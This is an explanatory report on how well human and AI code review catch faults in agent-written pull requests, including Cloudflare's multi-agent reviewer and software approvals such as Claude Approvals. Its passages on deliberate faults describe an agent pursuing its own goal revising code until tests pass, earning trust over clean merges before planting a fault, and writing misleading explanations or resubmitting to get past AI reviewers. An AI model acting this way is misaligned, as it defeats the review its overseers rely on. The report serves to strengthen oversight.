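METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a full reading of the code. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed human-written tests that the agent couldn't see. METR then read 15 of the attempts and found that none was ready to merge, though four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one had a fault in its core logic. METR estimated very roughly that a person would need 26 minutes to finish each one.

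METR (2026) ran a larger comparison with four maintainers of three open-source projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes) by AI models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. METR made this adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

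Some of the rejected patches had untidy code, while others broke something else or didn't fix the problem. Careful reading can therefore reveal faults that tests miss. But METR didn't know in advance which patches were faulty, so it couldn't count the faults the maintainers missed. The maintainers worked without CI results, and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. Newer models may also do better.

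### How many planted faults people find

Researchers need code with known faults to measure what reviewers miss. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 developers a change with two planted vulnerabilities. They asked some to review it as usual and others to focus on security.

| Planted vulnerability | Found in an ordinary review (33 developers) | Found in a security review (117 developers) |
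|---|---|---|
| An error message that includes sensitive information | 3% | 46% |
| Passwords protected by MD5, a method that attackers can break quickly | 21% | 62% |

Eight of the 33 developers in the first group (24%) found at least one vulnerability, compared with 84 of the 117 in the second (72%). The paper's eightfold figure for the effect of the instruction is an odds ratio, though it is described there as an increase in likelihood. The share of developers who found a vulnerability roughly tripled.

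Some developers in the security group also received a checklist, but they did no better, even when it contained only relevant items. Some of those who did an ordinary review said they had concentrated on the code's structure, and one had assumed that someone else would assess security. Alice could therefore help Bob a good deal by asking him to check who can see which payments.

The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code with little at stake, so Bob might do better on the shop's own code. He might do worse on a long diff, because the experiment used only one short task.

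Bugs are harder to find in larger changes. When Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on their collection of bugs, the odds of finding a bug fell by 41% for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of diff size. At that rate, a 50% chance of detection drops to 37%. They cite earlier research that found people also review larger changes less effectively and make fewer useful comments on them. The AI reviewers also had more difficulty with changes that mixed application code, tests and settings. If the agent had put the payment history in a separate pull request, Bob would have been more likely to follow it properly.

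People had caught about half of the bugs in that collection before merging, but that share doesn't measure how well reviewers do, because the researchers included equal numbers of open-source bugs from before and after merging. The collection also couldn't include bugs that nobody ever found.

### Labels and automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, could make reviewers too lenient with agents' code, although some may be stricter because they distrust it.

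*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Labels presented some sections as AI-generated, though people had written all the code. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled sections, up to 60% longer for the more complex ones. But the distance their eyes jumped between stops, which the researchers used to judge how thoroughly people read, hardly changed. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many the participants found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

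*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers rated four pieces of code. They rated the same code higher when the author's stated job title was senior, but a note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference. If an agent opens pull requests under a senior engineer's name, reviewers may therefore rate its code higher because of that engineer's seniority.

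The note presented a person as the author and AI as a tool, so the result may not apply to code that an agent wrote alone. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, and some engineers left no comments on them until the researchers required at least one comment. The study analysed ratings and the number of comments, which don't show whether the engineers found the bugs.

An experiment that Yang and colleagues summarise measured detection more directly. Expert developers who received AI-written review comments found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The comments had drawn their attention elsewhere, which is a drawback of relying on automated advice, but the experiment doesn't show how people treat code that an agent wrote. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* lists reviewers' automation bias and fatigue among the questions that still need experiments.

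### Quality after merging

Comments on agents' pull requests are most often about whether the code works, followed by refactoring, documentation and style, according to a study by Haider and Zimmermann that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites. Older studies of human-written code found that most review findings concerned how easy the code was to understand and change. Reviewers may be right to look harder for functional faults in agents' work, but untidy code also slows later work on the project.

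Few studies follow agents' code after merging. Qi and colleagues cite one by Cynthia and colleagues, which examined 1,210 merged bug fixes and found that acceptance was a poor indicator of the code's later quality. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for research that links each pull request to later defects and repairs.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites studies of human-written code that associate low review coverage, and reviewers who don't know the module, with more defects after release. This is some evidence that review matters, but projects with thorough review may also be better run in other ways, so review may not explain the whole difference.

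### How many faults get through

Suppose agents open 1,000 pull requests, 50 of which contain a serious fault. If CI catches 60% of the faults, 20 remain. If reviewers catch half of those, 10 reach the main branch, or about one for every 100 pull requests. With *F* faults, a share *c* caught by CI, and a share *r* of the remainder caught by reviewers, the number that get through is

*F*(1 − *c*)(1 − *r*) = 50 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10

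These numbers are invented, and assuming that reviewers catch half may be generous. It's roughly what the developers in Braz and colleagues' experiment achieved when they knew to look for security problems. Other assumptions give worse results:

| What reviewers do with the 20 faults that CI leaves | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
| Catch half | 10 |
| Catch 21%, the better of the two rates in an ordinary review | 16 |
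| Catch 3%, the worse of those rates | 19 |
| Catch half, but review only 39% of pull requests | 16 |
| Catch 3, because they mostly notice faults that CI also catches | 17 |

The 39% comes from Duma and colleagues, who found no recorded review of any kind on 61% of agent-written pull requests. Some people may have read the code without leaving a record.

The last row shows why *r* has to refer to the faults that CI missed. Suppose reviewers working alone would catch half of the original 50 faults. If 22 of those 25 are among the 30 that CI catches, reviewers remove only three of the remaining 20. This much overlap is realistic because a fault that is obvious to a reader is often easy to test for.

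### What 300 clean merges show

A team might trust its record more than these estimates. Suppose the shop merges 300 of the agent's changes and none causes harm. If each merge independently causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of 300 clean merges is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1% this is 4.9%, so higher rates would be hard to reconcile with the record. For *n* clean merges, the upper bound on *p* with 95% confidence is about

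*p* ≤ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from −ln 0.05. For 300 merges the bound is about 1%, so the clean record barely rules out the 10 faults per 1,000 in the first calculation. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean merges, or about seven months at 20 merges per working day, and the shop might well have changed to a newer model by then.

The rule works only if the cases are alike. If most of the 300 merges corrected text on the website, they are weak evidence about the next change to the payments code.

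Harm also stays out of the record if nobody notices or reports it. A customer who sees a stranger's payment history may not report it, and the stranger may never find out. If people notice and report only a share *q* of harmful merges, the upper bound on the harm rate after *n* apparently clean merges becomes 3/(*nq*). With *q* = 20%, up to 5% of 300 apparently clean merges could have been harmful.

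### Faults that somebody hides on purpose

Both calculations assume that faults are accidental. Somebody who plants a fault can choose one that the tests don't cover and that reviewers are likely to miss. An attacker who controls the agent through injected instructions could have it revise the code until the tests pass, and an agent pursuing its own goal could do the same. The first calculation gives an ordinary fault a 20% chance of getting past both CI and review, but the chance could be close to 100% for a deliberate one.

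The skipped permission check would look the same in the diff whether the agent left it out by mistake or on purpose. If Bob caught it, he would probably ask for a correction and not look into it further.

A clean record gives little protection against deliberate harm, because an attacker can behave well for 300 merges and plant the fault in the next one. The xz Utils attacker, for example, did useful work before adding the backdoor.

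A good track record may even make the attack easier, because an attacker could earn the trust that comes with it. Qi and colleagues found that projects accepted 31% to 37% of performance fixes from agents with the weakest track records in the repository and 70% from those with the strongest. Almost nothing they measured about the fixes themselves explained which ones were accepted. Projects may often be right to trust agents with strong records.

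Tests that the agent can neither read nor change would be harder to plan around. The development team would have to keep them outside the repository where the agent works and limit what a failure reveals, since an agent could learn what the tests check by retrying many times.

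## AI reviewers and approvals given by software

If Bob has ten minutes to review Alice's pull request, he might trace the balance and never reach the payment history. An AI reviewer, a model-based system that comments on pull requests and sometimes approves or blocks them, can examine both in a few minutes and do the same for every other change the team produces. Some of these systems now give approvals that count towards a merge, so a change can reach customers without any person having read it.

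### From the diff to a decision

The simplest AI reviewer puts the diff into a prompt and asks a model to find bugs. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tried this early on. According to its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the model reported syntax errors that didn't exist and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. Cloudflare then built a multi-agent system that reviews merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) in four steps.

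1. Ordinary software removes files that people seldom read from the diff, such as lists of exact package versions, compressed code and most generated files.
2. It sorts the change by size. A change of up to ten lines normally gets one general reviewer. A change of more than 100 lines, or any change to a file whose path suggests security, gets up to seven specialists.
3. The specialists, which cover subjects such as security, performance and documentation, read the relevant parts of the diff. They can also open other files and search the repository. They label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion.
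4. A coordinator, usually running on a more capable model, combines duplicate findings and drops those it judges speculative or wrong. It can check the source code if it's unsure. It then posts one comment and a decision.

Access to the repository would help a specialist catch the skipped permission check, because it can search for every page that uses the function. The security specialist is also instructed to report missing authorisation checks in changed code. The saved balance is harder to catch because the code works as written, and only someone who knows the shop's rule about balances would object to it.

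A written rule can supply that knowledge. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* gives the example of a status panel that requests fresh data every time the page redraws. An older system behind the panel accepts only 50 requests a second, so a plan in the repository requires the panel to keep a saved copy. The reviewer flags the code for breaking that requirement. Alice could likewise add her ledger rule to the repository's review instructions, though the model might still miss a violation.

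### Cloudflare's blocks, overrides and costs

Cloudflare's coordinator follows a fixed set of rules for its decision:

| What the coordinator finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only suggestions | Approves |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approves with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraws any approval it gave earlier |
| Anything critical, or a risk to production | Requests changes, which blocks the merge |

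Cloudflare deliberately favours approval, so a single warning doesn't hold up an otherwise clean change. A human reviewer can also comment "break glass" to force an approval, whatever the AI found. This lets engineers release an urgent fix even if the model provider is down, and the system records each use of the override.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. It reviews a change again when the engineer pushes new commits, so the average merge request had 2.7 reviews. The median review took less than four minutes. Reviews cost $1.19 each on average, which comes to about $3.25 per merge request and about $156,000 for the month.

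Cloudflare's engineers used the override 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. Cloudflare is prouder of this figure than of any other, but it doesn't measure false alarms, because an engineer who gets a mistaken block may find it quicker to change the code than to argue. Engineers can also reply "won't fix", which the system treats as settling a finding, though Cloudflare doesn't say whether this works for critical findings. The figure leaves out faults the reviewer missed, since those don't lead to overrides.

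Cloudflare's system produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. The company's breakdown by specialist adds up to only 145,207, of which 7,425 were critical. Cloudflare says the security specialist had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but its table gives 8.6% for the code-quality specialist. It doesn't report how many of the critical findings were real. The coordinator also repeats unfixed findings at each new review, so the total may count some faults several times.

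Precision (the share of the reviewer's findings that are correct) and recall (the share of actual faults it finds) would better measure the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose 100 pull requests contain ten serious faults, and an AI reviewer reports 120 serious problems, including six of those ten faults. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 5%. If a coordinator then drops 80 of the findings, one of them correct, precision rises to 12.5% and recall falls to 50%. Developers will probably read 40 findings more carefully than 120, but the report will no longer show them the fault that the coordinator dropped.

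An AI reviewer's recall and false-alarm rate are both hard to measure. A benchmark built from known bugs can't test recall on bugs that nobody has found yet, and it may count a correct finding as a false alarm because the bug isn't on its list.

Cloudflare doesn't present its system as a replacement for human review. It says AI reviewers often don't know why a system is designed the way it is, can't confirm that every program relying on a changed interface has been updated, and struggle with bugs that depend on exact timing.

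### Merge rates under AI-only review

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared agent-written pull requests that had review comments but no formal approval or refusal. The data come from AIDev, a public dataset also used in several of the studies of human review.

| Who left review comments | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
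|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only software | 281 | 127 (45.20%) | 98 | 56 |
| Only people | 1,176 | 804 (68.37%) | 254 | 118 |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people. That may be right, but the merge rates they report are weak evidence for it, and they caution that correlation doesn't establish cause.

A maintainer is more likely to comment on a pull request she hopes to merge. If she ignores the unpromising ones, they will have comments only from software and a low merge rate, however good those comments are. The comparison also doesn't match pull requests by project, author or task. Some of the gap comes from pull requests that were still open, and without those the merge rates are 56% and 76%.

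A person may have read a pull request labelled "only software" and merged or closed it without leaving a review comment. The software also included GitHub's security scanner, which is not an AI reviewer in the usual sense and commented on 36 of the 98 closed pull requests.

A lower merge rate isn't necessarily worse. If an AI reviewer correctly reports that a change to a shop's code would expose customers' payments and the author abandons the change, the merge rate falls but the shop is better off.

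Chowdhury and colleagues attribute much of the abandonment to noise. In 60.2% of the closed pull requests that only software had commented on, fewer than a third of the comments raised a serious or important issue, according to a keyword-based method. But they didn't measure the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy.

They also cite a larger analysis in which developers acted on 60% of people's comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI reviewers' comments, depending on the tool. This is better evidence that many AI comments weren't useful, although developers can also ignore correct comments. The pull requests in the merge-rate study date from 2025, and current models may do better.

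### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

A second AI reviewer can add much less than its own test results suggest if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of faults, so the first misses 40 out of 100. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses 40% of those 40 faults, and 16 get past both. If it instead misses 80% of them, 32 get past both.

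In both cases the second reviewer misses 40 faults in total. In the worse case, 32 of them are faults that the first reviewer also missed, and only eight are faults that the first one caught. Testing each reviewer separately therefore can't reveal the difference. If both reviewers miss a share *m* of faults, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, with 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for identical ones. In the worse case here, *ρ* is about 0.67.

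A weaker second reviewer can be more useful than a stronger one if its mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. Suppose Bob misses 60% of all faults, including 60% of the 40 that the first AI reviewer missed. Bob is a worse reviewer than either AI, but only 24 faults get past him and the first AI reviewer, compared with 32 for the two similar AI reviewers.

An AI reviewer is likely to miss some of the same errors as the agent that wrote the code, partly because companies train models on much of the same public text and code. An agent that wrote the payment history without accounting for a second request may miss the problem again as a reviewer. Chowdhury and colleagues note that AI reviewers often check code written by an agent from the same provider. In experiments outside code review, different language models have chosen the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain, and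 models acting as judges have tended to favour their own output. Most of those experiments used exam questions, summaries or chat answers, so the size of the effect for code is uncertain.

Reviewing in a new session can reduce the problem, because the reviewer doesn't have the history that led the agent to its mistake and is told to look for faults. Using a model from another company probably helps too. Cloudflare's specialist reviewers have different instructions, but by default the ones for security, performance and code quality use the same small set of models, so seven specialists are unlikely to catch as much as seven independent reviewers would.

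### Approvals that count

Every Copilot review on GitHub now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment alone doesn't affect merging, but an administrator can let Copilot submit approvals that count toward the required number. This option is off by default. A company can forbid it everywhere or leave the choice to each repository's administrators, who can limit it to certain file paths. For example, a shop could allow it for help pages but not for payments.

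If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves a pull request, GitHub dismisses the approval "just like a human reviewer's". But GitHub dismisses people's approvals only when an optional setting is on, so administrators should check how that setting affects Copilot's approvals in their repositories.

Other vendors' AI reviewers can also approve pull requests. According to *Auto approve PRs*, Greptile bases its approval only on its own assessment and can approve even when a person has requested changes. If Bob requests changes to Alice's pull request, GitHub by default lets Alice dismiss his objection. She could then merge without a second person's agreement wherever Greptile's approval counts toward the required approvals.

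### What Claude Ship may approve or merge

Anthropic launched Claude Ship for GitHub repositories on 24 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes its three parts, two of which are still in beta.

| Part | Changes the code? | Approves? | Merges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Review, which posts findings | No | No | No |
| PR Steward, which fixes failing checks, merge conflicts and reviewers' complaints | Yes | No | No |
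| Claude Approvals, which applies the team's approval policy | No | Yes, where the policy allows it | No, but its approval can satisfy the last condition for a merge |

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that a change can go from pull request to merge without human involvement if GitHub's auto-merge is on and a suitable policy is in place. Developers can also start the process with the `/ship` command, in which case their permissions and the branch rules determine what Claude may merge.

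Anthropic says that Claude can approve "routine" changes, but the team defines what is routine in a policy file. The file sets how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the strictest rule applies if several match a pull request. The policy can also use classifiers, which are conditions written in ordinary language that a model checks against each change. A classifier could catch a payments change in a shared helper file that a path rule would miss, but it depends on the model's judgement.

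In one of Anthropic's examples, a product manager asked Claude Tag about a confusing page of documentation, and Claude Tag opened a pull request to correct it. Code Review found nothing that should block the change, a documentation reviewer and Claude Approvals both approved it, and it was merged the same evening. A mistake in that change would have been easy to correct.

Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it reverted fell by over 40%. The number of reverts may still have grown, since twice as many merges with a 40% lower revert rate would produce 1.2 times as many reverts. Anthropic describes Claude's review as one layer of a broader process, so the figures don't isolate its effect, and The Tech Portal points out that nobody has checked them independently. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service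 hands the reins to agents* quotes the company's warning that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues."

### The two-person rule when software approves

Alice can't give the required approval for work she asked Copilot to do, so until September 2026 the change would normally have waited for Bob's approval. If an administrator now lets Copilot approve changes to the payments folder, its approval can replace his. GitHub's announcement makes no exception for pull requests that Copilot's own agent wrote, so no one would have to read the code written for Alice's faster page.

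GitHub would still show the pull request as meeting its approval requirement. The change would fail SLSA's two-person rule, though, because only humans can be trusted persons under SLSA. The second account didn't add another person's knowledge or responsibility to the review.

When software approves changes, people still decide the policy it follows. Letting it approve changes to a folder affects every later change to that folder, perhaps thousands of them. Claude Approvals reads its policy from the default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the policy for itself, but once merged it could loosen the policy for later ones. Changes to the policy file should therefore need two people's approval, even in a repository where software approves most other changes.

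Anthropic says that separation of duties holds only if branch protection requires a person's approval. Requiring a set number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval. Anthropic advises teams to require approval from code owners, give every path an owner and make sure the owners are people. It also recommends dismissing old approvals after new commits, switching off bypasses and keeping the owners' credentials away from agents.

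A ruleset that requires approval from a team with only human members would also work. Charlie Labs points out that auto-merge doesn't get around such a rule, because it waits until the pull request meets every requirement.

Dismissing old approvals becomes more important when agents also do the follow-up work. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes how, on the Claude Code team, after a reviewer finds an issue, an agent can fix it before the author returns to the pull request. This saves the author an interruption, but the merged code may differ from the code a person last looked at.

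### Testing the software before it can approve

Some vendors let a team see what their software would have approved before its decisions have any effect. cubic's *Auto approval* calls this shadow mode and suggests that a documentation repository could move to real approvals much sooner than a payments repository. Anthropic recommends that most customers start Claude Approvals in a similar observe-only mode.

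Even in observe mode, Claude Approvals could leave a team with less review than before. In *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, ryanvale (2026), a developer writing on a Taiwanese IT site, points out that the check usually ends as "neutral" in this mode, which GitHub treats as a pass. Someone who sees the pass may wrongly conclude that Claude reviewed the code. Adding the policy file can also stop automatic Code Review on pull requests whose files all fall under the policy, unless a matching rule asks for it.

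In the trial, the team should count the faulty changes that the software would have approved, because its overall rate of agreement with the reviewer can be misleading. If 5% of changes contain a serious fault, software that approves everything will agree with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time. With 5% of changes faulty, 300 pull requests would include about 15 faulty ones. Even if the software refused all 15, the team could be 95% confident only that it misses no more than about 18% of such faults. The trial also can't reveal faults that both Bob and the software miss, because the team can count only the faults that Bob finds.

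### Writing for the reviewer

An AI reviewer reads text that the author of the change controls, including the description, code comments and replies to earlier findings. An attacker, or an agent pursuing its own goal, can write that text to influence the decision. Cloudflare strips merge requests of markers that could make an author's text look like part of the system's instructions. That blocks one method, but it would not stop a false and convincing explanation of why a change is safe, which needs no such markers.

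Auto mode judges an agent's commands, not its pull requests, but tests of it give a rough idea of how well models resist manipulation. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), none of the 720 prompt injection attacks that Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried on Claude models running in auto mode succeeded. In the same benchmark, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's comparable feature. In a different test, which used simulated cyberattacks designed to expose weaknesses, auto mode's classifier missed 12% of attacks, and 7% after improvements.

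Repeated attempts also help an attacker get past an AI reviewer. If each review independently has a 40% chance of missing a particular fault, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three reviews misses it. Cloudflare's coordinator receives its earlier findings when it reviews a change again, which makes it harder to get a fault through by resubmitting within one merge request. A team can also have a person look at a blocked change that is submitted repeatedly.

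### Adding a reader or replacing one

The best argument for AI review is that many changes would otherwise get no careful review. At the company that doubled its output, about a third of pull requests had no human review by April 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that customers say many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired after 50 diffs or late on a Friday, and it can check every use of a function when Bob would check two. It may not read every line, though. Cloudflare's system removes lists of package versions before the agents see the diff, and a harmful package could enter through one of those lists.

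The objections to AI reviewers are just as serious. An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, in which case its approval makes people more confident even though it has caught few faults. Someone who finds a way to mislead the reviewer can use the same method on every repository that relies on it. The reviewer may not know what the shop promised its customers about their balances. If its approval leads to harm, a person still has to answer for it, and that person may never have seen the change. Its comments can also distract people from serious faults, as happened in the experiment with expert reviewers that Yang and colleagues describe.

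Most of these objections apply much more strongly to approvals than to comments and blocks. Suppose Bob and the AI reviewer each miss 40% of faults. If the AI reviewer comments and Bob still has to approve, between 16% and 32% of faults get past both in the two cases worked out above. If its approval replaces his, 40% get through. A mistaken approval can also let a stranger read a customer's payments, which is worse than the engineering time lost to a mistaken block.

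Replacing Bob loses very little on pull requests he would have approved after twenty seconds, and it may give him more time for the payments code. The shop could let software approve spelling corrections on its help pages, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. For changes to payments, permissions and the approval policy itself, the shop should keep letting the AI reviewer comment and block, but still require Bob's approval.
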